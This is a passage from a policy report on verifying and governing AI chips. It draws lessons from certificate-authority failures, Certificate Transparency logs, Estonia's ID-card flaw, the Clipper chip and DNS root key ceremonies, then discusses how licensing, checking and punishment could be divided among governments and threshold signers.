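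Private companies lose keys too. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of American officials, including the Commerce Secretary, who oversees BIS. The State Department noticed the intrusion and alerted Microsoft. The case is a reason for governments and companies to monitor each other's systems rather than leave all the keys with one of them.

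### Skill from the AI institutes

The United States and Britain each have a government institute that might supply specialists. The two governments announced them as AI safety institutes in November 2023 and renamed them in 2025. The American one, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which, like BIS, is in the Commerce Department. The British AI Security Institute has attracted staff from leading AI companies, partly by paying more than the civil service usually does.

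Their main work is testing AI models. That experience would help a domestic regulator decide what a training run was for, and staff who attack models may also be good at finding weaknesses in a checking system. But few of them need to know how to extract a key from a chip or review its boot code. NIST's encryption specialists are better suited to that work. NIST runs a programme with Canada in which private laboratories test encryption devices against a federal standard and the government decides whether to approve them. NIST could extend that programme to the hardware that protects chip keys.

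NIST may not have the money to help BIS, however. The House bill for fiscal 2027 would give BIS its full request but cut NIST's main research account to $725 million, $119 million less than the year before.

### Smaller importing states

Most importing states have no equivalent of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and no AI institute, yet they are under growing pressure to police chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told Congress that smugglers often use shell companies in places with limited capacity to enforce the rules. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule published in November, requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report on their chips. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face penalties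 such as import restrictions. US officials may find it hard to tell whether a government that fails to stop evasion has too few inspectors or doesn't want to look.

A smaller state has the advantage of being close to its chips. With 50,000 chips and the same error rate, it would get 50 false alerts a week, probably from a few dozen buildings at most. Its inspectors could drive to those buildings and would know the local companies and language. BIS would have to send one of its few officers abroad.

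A small state can run a national system of secret keys, but a flaw in a supplier's chips can put it at risk. Estonia, with 1.3 million people, has identity cards with a secret key that citizens use to sign documents and vote online. In August 2017 researchers warned the government that a flaw in the cards' chips, made by the German company Infineon, could let attackers work out the secret keys. About 760,000 cards were at risk. Estonia developed a fix that people could install from home, and in November it suspended the certificates of cards that still had the flaw.

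The government responded competently but learned of the problem late. The researchers had told Infineon in February. Estonia later sued Gemalto, the card maker, alleging that it had generated some keys outside the chips, and they settled in 2021. A small state that verified AI chips would depend even more on its supplier, since Nvidia could sell elsewhere if it disliked the state's demands. Several importers could negotiate together for source code, early warnings and current approved values. They could also share a laboratory and a team of specialists, while each kept its own inspectors and made its own decisions.

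### What a government can contract out

A government can hire others for most of the technical work. Contractors could operate the landmark servers, maintain the registry's software, watch the system at night and stage test attacks. Certified private operators could make the first visit to a suspicious site. The government itself should choose the rules, decide whether to accept or reject an explanation, and impose any penalties. It should also hold at least one of the keys needed to sign a verdict.

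Signed evidence makes such contractors unusually easy to supervise. The government can store a copy of every attestation and repeat the contractor's check with its own software, which for a million chips means fewer than two checks a second. If the contractor passed a chip with unapproved firmware, the two results would differ. Timings are harder to repeat, because only the landmark server recorded when the reply arrived. The government would need a few servers of its own, in places the contractor didn't know about, to test the contractor's measurements.

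A chip agency would also need employees who understood the results better than the FAA's key engineers understood the 737 MAX's flight-control software. Ten good engineers could question a contractor's false-alarm rate or reject a chipmaker's excuse for a missing update. Without any, the agency would have to approve whatever results the contractor sent.

Estonia also relied heavily on contractors. Gemalto made its cards and a private company issued the certificates, but the government decided when to suspend the certificates. At the end of 2018, the government began issuing cards from another manufacturer. A government could replace a chip-verification contractor in the same way if it owned the registry and could revoke the old contractor's keys.

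## What web certificate failures and public logs show

Estonia could suspend its flawed identity cards because it knew which cards they were, but organisations that issue website certificates have sometimes been unable to identify which of their own were false. This matters for AI chips because a chip's verifier would also rely on certificates issued by someone else.

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site's server sends a certificate. The browser accepts the certificate if its chain of signatures leads to a certificate authority in the browser's root store, a list that the maker of the browser or operating system maintains. These lists are long because websites in every country need certificates. Each authority on the list can also certify others beneath it, so a browser trusts hundreds of authorities in total.

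Nearly all certificate authorities can vouch for any website, so an attacker needs to compromise only the weakest one. Suppose a browser trusts 300 authorities, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding a serious failure in a given year. If failures are independent, the chance that all 300 avoid one is 0.999^300, or about 74 per cent, which leaves about a 26 per cent chance of at least one serious failure each year.

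Trust can also spread by accident. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* records that between 2009 and 2016 Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, regularly vouched for the US federal certificate system. This seems to have made Firefox trust every certificate in that system, including those from authorities without an audit. Mozilla had never approved the federal system, and Symantec did not tell Mozilla about the link, which came to light in February 2016.

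### DigiNotar and the users in Iran

DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued certificates for websites and for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs how DigiNotar failed. An intruder entered its web servers on 17 June 2011, reached its certificate-issuing servers on 1 July and created the first false certificate on 10 July.

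DigiNotar noticed the false certificates on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test that compared its certificates with its office records. It revoked the ones it could find, hired a security firm and by the end of the month believed it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a certificate for Google's sites. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, found that the certificate's serial number did not appear in the company's records.

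From early August, somebody used that certificate to intercept traffic between Google and people in Iran. On 28 August, a Gmail user there posted a warning that the Chrome browser had shown him. Chrome detected the fraud because Google had built in an extra check for its own sites. This was 49 days after the intruder created the certificate and 40 days after DigiNotar learned of the break-in.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, including some for Skype, Facebook and the CIA, and could not rule out others. About 298,000 internet addresses had encountered the false Google certificate, 95 per cent of them in Iran. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that still trusted the company followed. A court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

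Despite its other lapses, DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a tamper-resistant device in a secured room, and staff unlocked them with smartcards. An independent auditor examined the company every year, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. But if staff leave a key unlocked, an intruder who controls the servers can use it without stealing it, because the device will sign whatever the servers send. A chipmaker's certificate authority would face the same danger, since it has to sign certificates for new chips all day.

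The company also kept its activity records on the servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder tampered with those records. Investigators could no longer tell which certificates were genuine, so all of them had to be discarded.

DigiNotar's system for reporting revoked certificates made matters worse by returning "good" when a browser checked a certificate that the company had no record of issuing. The technical standard then allowed this. On 1 September, DigiNotar began rejecting every certificate missing from its records. A chip verifier should apply this stricter rule from the start, because checking only that Nvidia has not revoked a certificate would miss a forgery that Nvidia doesn't know about.

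### Symantec's tests and its partners

By 2015, Chrome required certificate authorities to publish the certificates with the most thorough identity checks in public logs. On 14 September that year, a Symantec authority issued one of these certificates for google.com without Google's permission. Google found it in the logs and announced it four days later. In *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) wrote that the certificate came from an internal Symantec test, was valid for one day and had probably put no users at risk.

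Symantec then reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. Sleevi (2015) reports in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google found several more in the logs with "a few minutes of work". After another audit, Symantec admitted to 164 more certificates covering 76 domain names, and to 2,458 for unregistered domain names. Google had noticed the google.com entry within days, but Mozilla dates the practice back to 2009, so the wider problem had lasted more than six years. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

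On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, publicly reported another set of suspicious certificates, as Symantec later acknowledged. They came from CrossCert, a South Korean company that could issue certificates in Symantec's name. Investigators confirmed 127 faulty certificates, the oldest from 2010. Most were less than three months old, which suggests that compulsory logging had shortened the time it took to detect them.

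CrossCert was one of four partners with this power, and Symantec relied mainly on audits to supervise them. Mozilla found that CrossCert had narrowed its audit to save money, and that another partner had used an unlicensed auditor. CrossCert's employees could also override warnings in Symantec's software, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides. The pollution audits in Gujarat failed for similar reasons.

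Google put the number of affected certificates at 30,000 or more, but Symantec called Google's statements "exaggerated and misleading", according to CircleID's *Google to Distrust Symantec Issued Certificates Amid Misuse* (2017). The two sides seem to have been counting different things. Only 127 certificates were known to be faulty, but the four partners had issued roughly 30,000, and nobody could be sure they had checked them properly. If a factory's security failed, a chip regulator would face the same argument over whether to reject only the chips it could show were false or every chip from that factory.

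### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The network company Cloudflare runs a free service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that converts websites' names into numerical addresses. Anyone who could impersonate it might see which sites people visit or send them to fake ones. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had entered addresses incorrectly during internal tests.

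Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no sign that anyone misused the certificates. Fina said that the matching private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not confirm this. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software did not.

Fina had put the certificates in public logs, but the first public report of them appeared on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first certificate was issued. Cloudflare mishandled two private reports over the next two days. On 3 September, Zhang (2025) described three of the certificates in *Incident Report*, posted to a public mailing list. Cloudflare then responded, and the next morning Fina revoked the certificates that were still valid.

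Cloudflare was well placed to notice sooner, since it runs a log and offers customers alerts about new certificates for their sites. But its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. It also had not turned alerts on for all its own names, because it had too many legitimate certificates for staff to review every alert. After Zhang's report drew attention to Fina, other readers searched the logs and within about a day found another suspect certificate, for an address belonging to Oracle.

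### How Certificate Transparency works

The public logs in the Symantec and Fina cases are part of a system called Certificate Transparency, which engineers developed after the DigiNotar attack. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe how it works:

1. **Submission.** Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to a log. The log accepts it only if its chain of signatures ends at an authority the log recognises, which keeps out junk.
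2. **Promise.** The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits it to adding the entry within a set time. The authority can put the timestamp inside the finished certificate. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs.
3. **Hash tree.** The log hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair and continues until one hash remains. The log signs this top hash, which would change if anyone altered any entry.
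4. **Inclusion proof.** Anyone with a certificate can ask the log to prove that the certificate is in the tree.
5. **Consistency proof.** Anyone who saved an old top hash can ask the log to prove that the new tree still contains all the old entries, unchanged and in the same order.
6. **Monitoring.** Website owners, or services working for them, read the new entries and look for certificates the owners did not request.

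Suppose a log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D. It hashes A with B and C with D, then hashes the two results together to get the top hash. To prove that C is in the log, it needs to supply only two hashes, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The person checking hashes C, combines that hash with D's, combines the result with the AB hash and compares the final hash with the signed top hash.

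If the log then adds three more certificates, the old four-entry tree becomes the left half of a seven-entry tree. The consistency proof is a single hash, that of the right half. Anyone who kept the old top hash can combine it with this hash and should get the new top hash. If the log had removed or changed A, the result would not match.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof, so a log with n entries needs at most

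log₂ n, rounded up.

In a log of one million entries, the proof that an entry is included has at most 20 hashes, because log₂ 1,000,000 is about 19.9. With the usual 32-byte hashes, that is at most 640 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. Chip logs would also be quick to check because the proofs stay short. Weekly verdicts on a million chips would add 52 million entries a year, and proving that any one of them is in a log of that size would take at most 26 hashes.

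None of these proofs shows that an entry is correct. An authority can log a false certificate, receive valid timestamps and use the certificate immediately. Google's browser accepted logged certificates from Symantec until somebody read the entries and objected. The 1.1.1.1 certificates went unnoticed in the logs for months because the people who would have known they were wrong were not checking.

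The logs still make an attack like the one on DigiNotar harder to hide. If browsers had required proof of logging in 2011, they would have rejected the fraudulent Google certificate unless the intruder published it in a log. Tampering with DigiNotar's servers would not have erased the entry, because other organisations would have held copies.

This protection works only where somebody enforces it. Most programs that look up website names do not require proof that a certificate was logged, so Cloudflare called the discovery of Fina's certificates "a lucky one". Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, and any such program that trusted Fina would still have accepted them.

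A dishonest log operator could also show one tree to its victims and another to everyone else. Each tree would be consistent with itself, so the proofs would not reveal the deception. Laurie and colleagues conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party until they have some way to compare what different people see. In a log for a chip treaty, the United States, China and a third country could each check the consistency proof and sign the top hash. If verifiers accepted only a top hash with all three signatures, the operator could not deceive one country without help from the others.

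### What chip logs could contain

Laurie and colleagues note that the same method could log any kind of data, if there is a rule for what the log accepts. A chip log could require a chain of signatures leading to a recognised chipmaker. The table lists some possible entries.

| Entry | What it could expose | What it might give away | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip certificate | Two certificates for one serial number, or more certificates than chips | Production figures and, if it names owners, who has the chips | Hash only, with full records for factory inspectors |
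| Firmware release | Special firmware for a single data centre | Little, if the log omits the code | Public hash; approved inspectors read the code |
| Operating licence | A licence for a banned user | Who is computing, and how much | Sealed entry that a court or auditor can open |
| Verdict | A result that the verifier later changed | Locations, weak machines and current investigations | Sealed entry that the owner can open at once and auditors later |

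Firmware is the best thing to log first. A verifier could reject any attestation that listed firmware missing from the log, much as browsers reject certificates without timestamps from a public log. If a chipmaker secretly signed a special version for one customer, it would have to publish the hash or let the chip fail its check. If it published the hash, inspectors would see a release they had never reviewed. The log would not help if the hardware that measures the firmware reported false measurements.

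Some companies already do something similar for AI services. Gloria Z describes products from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil that run AI models in protected hardware, so users can check that the company can't see their data. Gloria Z writes that this check is meaningful only if the companies also provide transparency logs or ways to audit the code.

Chip certificates are harder to monitor than web certificates. A website's owner can spot a forged certificate in the log because it knows which ones it ordered, but a chip that doesn't exist has no owner to check the log. Someone would have to compare the log with an independent count of the chips leaving the factory. If inspectors counted 100,000 chips in a month and the log gained 100,400 certificates, the chipmaker would have to explain the extra 400.

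Logging verdicts would stop a verifier from quietly changing them later but would not reveal any it left out. A better design would log each chip's evidence on arrival and require a verdict within, say, seven days. Auditors could then see which evidence had no verdict and which chips had stopped sending evidence. The chip's owner could keep the inclusion proof as a receipt.

Much of this information is too sensitive to publish, as it would be in a chip registry. A log can instead publish commitments, like the fingerprints proposed for training records. The simplest commitment is a hash, but a plain hash would be unsafe. If the log hashed each serial number together with the word "pass" or "fail", anyone with a list of a million serial numbers could hash all two million combinations in about a second, compare them with the log, and learn which chips had passed.

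Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this. The verifier gives the number and the original entry to the chip's owner, who can recompute the hash and confirm that the log contains the right verdict. An auditor can later demand the same information for a random sample of entries. The number of entries could still reveal how many chips a factory made in a given month, unless the log released them in batches of a fixed size.

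Keeping log entries secret would prevent outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Ayer was an independent researcher when he reported CrossCert's certificates, and outsiders noticed the ones for 1.1.1.1 before Cloudflare did. A log that only certain governments and auditors could read would keep some outside scrutiny, provided those readers had enough staff to examine the entries and permission to report what they found. Firmware hashes can stay fully public, so outside researchers could still monitor the part of the system where a single bad entry could affect the most chips.

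### Who could withdraw trust

Browser makers enforce the rules for web certificates. They can do this without a treaty because a website loses most of its visitors if its certificate fails in Chrome, and a certificate authority can't sell certificates that browsers reject.

Browsers removed DigiNotar within about a week of the public warning, but Symantec was too big to remove that quickly. Google reported that Symantec had issued more than 30 per cent of valid certificates in January 2015, and that it accounted for 42 per cent of the certificate checks in Firefox, although that figure overstated its importance. Removing it immediately would have broken a large part of the web and taught people to ignore security warnings.

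Google and Mozilla therefore followed a shared timetable, described in Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Symantec had to stop issuing certificates from its old systems by December 2017. In April 2018 Chrome rejected those issued before June 2016, when Google's logging rule for Symantec took effect. *Symantec Legacy PKI*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, calls these the certificates most at risk. Chrome began rejecting the rest in October 2018, 21 months after Ayer's report. By then Symantec had agreed to sell its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert.

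Browser makers have used this power since then. According to Cloudflare, Chrome and Mozilla said they would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another large authority, after November 2024. Entrust arranged to supply its customers with certificates through a competitor.

But browser makers are not neutral judges. Chrome made an exception for a few independently run and audited authorities beneath Symantec's roots. According to Mozilla, Google and Apple were the only outside companies left in Symantec's programme for such authorities by April 2017. Google had no evidence against these authorities, so the exception may have been justified, but Google was ruling on an arrangement it used itself. Mozilla also admits that it did not object when Symantec's 2015 audits reported violations.

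For AI chips, the closest equivalent to a browser is anyone who can refuse something the chip's owner wants. Cloud customers could use software that won't send confidential work to a chip with unlogged firmware. BIS could refuse the next shipment to a buyer whose chips failed the check, or refuse export licences for a chipmaker's products until the chipmaker published its firmware hashes. Members of a treaty could refuse to count unlogged chips as compliant. These refusals would matter to a cloud company that needs customers and new hardware, but much less to a state training a model in secret, because it has no customers to lose.

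Withdrawing trust in a chipmaker would also do far more damage than withdrawing it from a web authority. A website can get a replacement certificate from a competing authority, often within minutes, but a chip can't because only its manufacturer certifies its key. If verifiers stopped trusting Nvidia's root, every Nvidia chip would fail verification at once, including those of honest owners. Nvidia would know that no government was likely to do this, so the threat would have little effect on its behaviour.

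Smaller penalties would be more believable. A verifier could reject one chip model, or one of the provisioning authorities that sign chips' certificates, and still accept the rest. It could also refuse only chips certified after a certain date, as browsers did with Entrust's certificates. That would hurt the chipmaker's future sales but leave existing data centres running.

A log would make such a cut-off date much safer. Authorities date their own certificates and can backdate them, as Symantec did with one in 2013–14, though Mozilla found that this broke no rule. An independent log's timestamp is harder to fake. If a thief stole the provisioning authority's key in March, verifiers could keep accepting chips whose certificates were in the log by February and ask for physical checks of the others.

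A second organisation could also certify each chip's public key before the chip left the factory. If verifiers later lost confidence in Nvidia's certificates, they could rely on the second set, and honest owners could keep using their chips. This would give chip owners some of the choice that websites have. A second certificate would not help if Nvidia had kept copies of the chips' secret keys.

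## Dividing rule-setting, licensing and checking among different bodies

A second set of certificates would take one power away from Nvidia. Governments could go further and divide the whole job, so that no single body had to be fit for all of it. There are four powers to share out: setting the rule, issuing operating licences, checking attestations and punishing violations. (The roles in RFC 9334 mostly divide up the checking.)

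The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already combines similar powers over exported chips. *BIS's New 2026 License Review Process for AI Chips* (Yang and Shah, 2026) describes a case-by-case review in which exporters who find the policy unclear must ask BIS, which wrote the policy and also decides their applications. Unlike an export licence, which only permits a sale, an operating licence would give its issuer power over the chip for years after the sale.

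### What goes wrong with each pair

| Powers in one body | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Rules and licences | It can add a condition at every renewal, so buyers never know what they have agreed to |
| Rules and checks | It can redefine compliance after seeing the results, perhaps to hide its own failures |
| Rules and punishment | It can write a vague rule and use it against companies it dislikes |
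| Licences and checks | A faulty reading can stop a data centre before anyone else has looked at the evidence |
| Licences and punishment | Refusing a renewal becomes a penalty without a hearing |
| Checks and punishment | Companies hide honest mistakes from inspectors who can fine them |

In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report safety mistakes, including their own, but pilots were wary because the agency could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. A data centre that discovers it has lost twenty chips might likewise report the loss sooner to a body that can't fine it.

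The three pairs of powers that include licensing are probably the most dangerous to combine, because chips can stop working before their owner can appeal. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. If governments can make only one split, they should separate licensing from the other powers or do without licences.

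### What a split costs

Dividing the powers causes delay. The board of the IAEA, which can't punish states itself, reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The Council didn't impose sanctions over the country's nuclear program until October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a bomb.

Each body may also assume that another is dealing with a problem. For example, the aviation regulator's flight-test staff knew of changes to the 737 MAX that its certification engineers did not know about. Each transfer of evidence also gives spies another chance to steal it.

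Deadlines would reduce the delay. The checker might have one day to report a failed check, and the body that imposes penalties might have 30 days to act or explain in writing why it won't. Deadlines would not help if a government had decided to protect the violator.

### Two ways to assign the powers

The table assigns the powers in two cases: American chips in a Malaysian data centre, and a treaty in which the United States and China limit AI training.

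| Power | American chips in Malaysia | US-Chinese treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | The US Commerce Department, on terms agreed with Malaysia | Both governments jointly |
| Operating licences | Nobody | Nobody at first; later perhaps a group of states |
| Checking | A certified private operator for location, Malaysian inspectors for visits, and BIS for a random sample | Inspectors from each side, with an international body repeating some checks |
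| Punishing | US authorities for exporters; Malaysian courts for local companies | Each government for its own companies; the other government if a state cheats |

In the Malaysian case, the United States would give up a way to stop smuggled chips from working, but it could still refuse the next shipment. The Commerce Department would both set the rules for American exporters and punish violations, which is tolerable if courts can review its penalties.

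The treaty is weakest at punishing violations. The United States and China can each veto action by the Security Council, so if either caught the other cheating, it could do little except impose its own sanctions or resume training.

The best argument for licences in a treaty is that they could help with the "missing chips problem" described in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025). A state might claim to have lost 10,000 chips that it had really moved to a secret site. If a state that reported lost chips could prove that nobody was licensing them, the other side would have less reason to worry. But this is hard to prove, because it requires a record of every licence anyone has issued.

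### Where a licensing system can sit

Licences have to expire because an owner can block any signal that tells a chip to stop. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits in each chip, each controlling something the chip needs to work. Each circuit generates and sends out a random number. The licensing authority signs a licence for that number, giving the circuit an allowance of operations. When the allowance runs out, the circuit stops. The owner can't reuse an old licence because the next one must match a new number. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100's area.

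Harack and colleagues describe three options for where to put the system that signs the licences. The options differ most in what happens when a state leaves the agreement.

If China, as the inspected party, ran the system, it would license its own chips and the United States would monitor every licence it issued. China could leave the treaty and keep full use of its chips, which makes the arrangement easy to accept but means the treaty would need some other penalty for leaving. China could also keep the system's location secret to protect it from attack.

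If the verifier ran the system, the United States would license China's chips. If China left the agreement, its chips would stop working once their licences ran out, unless its engineers could break the locks. Harack and colleagues think a simple lock on a rack might be easy to break, and one built into the chip extremely hard. The United States could also leave and stop issuing licences, even if China had kept its promises.

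Harack and colleagues suggest that two states might accept this if each licensed the other's chips, much as nuclear rivals live with mutual vulnerability. The comparison is weaker than it looks because licences require both sides to keep acting, whereas nuclear deterrence requires them to refrain, and every renewal could cause a dispute. A state that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could also shut down its rival's without losing the use of its own.

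In a distributed system, several parties share the power to issue licences. A state that leaves may lose the use of its chips unless enough of the other parties keep supporting it. A departing state faces the same risk if the verifier holds the power. But if every party must sign, the departing state can also stop everyone else's chips by withholding its signature. An attacker could do the same by destroying one party's key. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in different places, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

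Location checks that lock a chip outside permitted places give similar power to whoever runs the landmark servers that confirm its location, because the operator could ignore requests from one company's chips. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest letting chips contact the servers anonymously and accept replies from servers run by several states.

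### How many holders should have to sign

A threshold signature relies on dividing a secret key into shares. For example, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, with each holder given one point on the line. A single point reveals nothing about the key because endless lines pass through it, but any two points are enough to draw the line and find the key. A curve that takes three points to draw would require three holders.

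In threshold signing, each holder uses its share of the key to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into an ordinary signature that a chip can check with one public key. The full key therefore never exists in one place, according to Ethereum IPTF, a group working on the Ethereum blockchain. The finished signature usually doesn't show who took part, so the holders also need a log of who signed. Some signature methods designed to resist quantum computers are still hard to split among holders, which matters for chips that may run for many years.

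Suppose five states hold shares, and each independently refuses or fails to sign 5 per cent of the time. If all five must sign, the chance that they do is 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent. The rule therefore blocks a licence about 23 per cent of the time. If only three must sign, a licence fails only when at least three holders are missing:

10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2 + 5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95 + 0.05^5 ≈ 0.0012

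That is about 0.1 per cent. (The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three or four missing holders out of five.)

| Signatures needed | Chance of a blocked licence | Who can block a licence | Who can license a banned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 23% | Any 1 | All 5 together |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | Any 2 | Any 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | Any 3 | Any 3 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.00003% | All 5 together | Any 1 |

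The difference grows with every renewal. With monthly licences, the chance of at least one blocked renewal in a year would be 95 per cent under the five-of-five rule and about 1.4 per cent under three-of-five. Licences that overlap by a few days would give holders time to fix a broken connection, or even to deliver the licence on a storage device, but would not help if a holder refused.

The five-of-five rule protects best against collusion, because any honest holder can stop an improper licence. However, a dishonest holder can use the same veto to demand concessions from everybody. Under three-of-five, three colluding holders can license a banned user or deny licences to an innocent one. Petrie and colleagues also mention the rule in the bottom row, under which a licence from any one government is enough. It protects owners well, since a chip would stop only if every government agreed to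 withhold its licence, but it is nearly useless for keeping chips from a state that has an ally among the holders.

These percentages are correct only if the holders act independently, and allies often don't. Suppose the five are the United States, Britain, Japan, China and Brazil, and the first three always act together. If that group refuses 5 per cent of the time, the three-of-five rule blocks 5 per cent of licences, more than forty times the earlier figure. The group can also license or refuse anyone without asking China or Brazil. Technical failures can be linked too. If all five states keep their shares in the same model of security device, a flaw in that model could affect every share.

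China would be very unlikely to accept that arrangement. A more plausible rule would require both American and Chinese signatures, plus one from any of three neutral states. Under the same 5 per cent assumption, this rule would block about 10 per cent of licences, almost entirely because either the United States or China could veto a licence. Blocking that many may be unavoidable if neither rival is to be able to outvote the other.

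### Changing the rules inside the chips

Chips that enforce rules themselves, as some versions of FlexHEG would, need a safe way to receive new rules. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, the manufacturer builds the public keys of several approvers into each chip. The approvers would be major states or groups of states, and smaller states could act jointly as one approver. A chip would accept an update only if every approver had signed it. Each update would expire after, say, three months, and the chip would lock if it hadn't received a newer one by then.

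Requiring unanimity makes it hard for one government to use the rules for its own ends. But it also lets the approver least worried about a danger block restrictions on it, and decisions take longer as the number of approvers grows.

Voting would be faster but would expose states to hostile majorities. If seven votes out of ten could pass a rule, a state would need four votes to block it. A state with only three votes might see the others pass a rule that slowed the type of chip it mainly used. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on something close to a veto.

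The expiry date stops owners from keeping an old, looser rule forever, but if negotiations fail, the chips shut down. In the worst case, a state that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips would refuse to sign, and everyone else's chips would stop while its own kept running.

Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules. If the number is too small, those approvers could sign a stricter update and then secretly extend the old rules for their own data centres. Chips could attest which version they run, but a cheating state could claim that some had gone missing in transit. Another idea, which needs more research, is to make each approver's signing device number its signatures and refuse to issue two that conflict. With only three approvers, a majority requirement would also let any two force concessions from the third.

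A guaranteed minimum of computing would make disputes over the rules less disruptive. When its rules expired, a chip would fall back on a permanent baseline instead of locking. Petrie and colleagues compare this baseline to a bill of rights. It could allow any work on a small cluster with slow outside connections, and tasks that authorities had already approved, such as running a particular AI model. A hospital could then keep using its model while governments argued. But nobody could reliably force owners to install a corrected baseline, so a loophole might be permanent. The baseline could also become too generous as developers learned to do more with fewer chips. Aarne and Petrie consider the baseline very hard to build into early devices.

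Another option is a ratchet, under which rules could only be loosened. Buyers would not have to fear new restrictions after the sale, but governments could not tighten the rules in response to a new danger or force owners to install a security fix.

Even with a well-designed update system, an agreement enforced by the chips themselves may be less stable than one that relies on checks alone. If one state breaks a checks-only agreement, the other can respond at once because nothing locks its chips. If the chips enforce the rules, the honest state would have to unlock its own chips first, giving the violator time to build a lead. Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements based on checks would probably be more stable, provided the checks work well enough to address the danger. This is a strong reason to leave punishment to governments rather than build it into the hardware.

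### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials with legal authority listen in. The government would split each chip's secret key into two parts, each useless without the other. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) named the two bodies that would each hold one part: the standards institute NIST and a division of the Treasury. An agency that wanted to listen to a call had to send each of them a written request certifying that it had authority for the wiretap.

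The government had asked for comments on the plan before it named the holders. Nearly all of the 298 comments from industry and individuals opposed it, according to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had collected 225 of them, so they were not a fair sample of public opinion. But some objected that the government could not be an independent holder of the keys, and the later choice of holders did not answer that objection. By June 1994 officials were considering holders outside the Cabinet departments, as NIST (1994) told a Senate subcommittee.

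Another key, shared by all the chips, let investigators read a chip's serial number. The Justice Department held half of this key, and the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, held the other half.

Few people bought the product. According to Crypto Museum, AT&T made the only telephone encryption device that used the chip. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* reports that the government was the device's only major customer and that most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years. The split keys were one reason for the poor sales, but the devices also cost more than $1,000 each, the encryption method was secret, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher, showed that users could disable the government's access and still encrypt their calls.

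A split between two agencies protects against a corrupt official or a thief who breaks into one of them, but it gives little protection against a decision by the government itself, because both agencies answer to the same president. Malaysia would gain little if Washington divided a licensing key between BIS and NIST, which are both in the Commerce Department. NIST expected that the foreign governments most likely to buy the chip would be those with limited technical skills that did not see the United States as a main threat.

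### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

Since 2010 the root, the top level of the internet's naming system, has carried digital signatures that let computers detect false answers when they look up a name. The signatures depend on a root key managed by ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California. Verisign, an American company, uses a second key to sign the root's records from day to day. Before each signing ceremony, Verisign sends ICANN the public keys for the next quarter, and ICANN signs them with the root key, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). Verisign's authority to sign therefore expires unless ICANN renews it, like an operating licence.

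The ceremonies usually take place four times a year, alternating between sites in Virginia and California. Each site has seven officers from the internet's technical community, at least three of whom must attend, and seven other volunteers hold shares for recovering the key (Filip, 2023, *Root Zone KSK ceremony*). Opening an officer's deposit box takes both the officer's key and one held by a staff member, who may not enter the safe room alone, according to the *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) from IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the ceremonies. Cameras record everything. ICANN (2010) reported that volunteers from more than ten countries came to the first ceremony.

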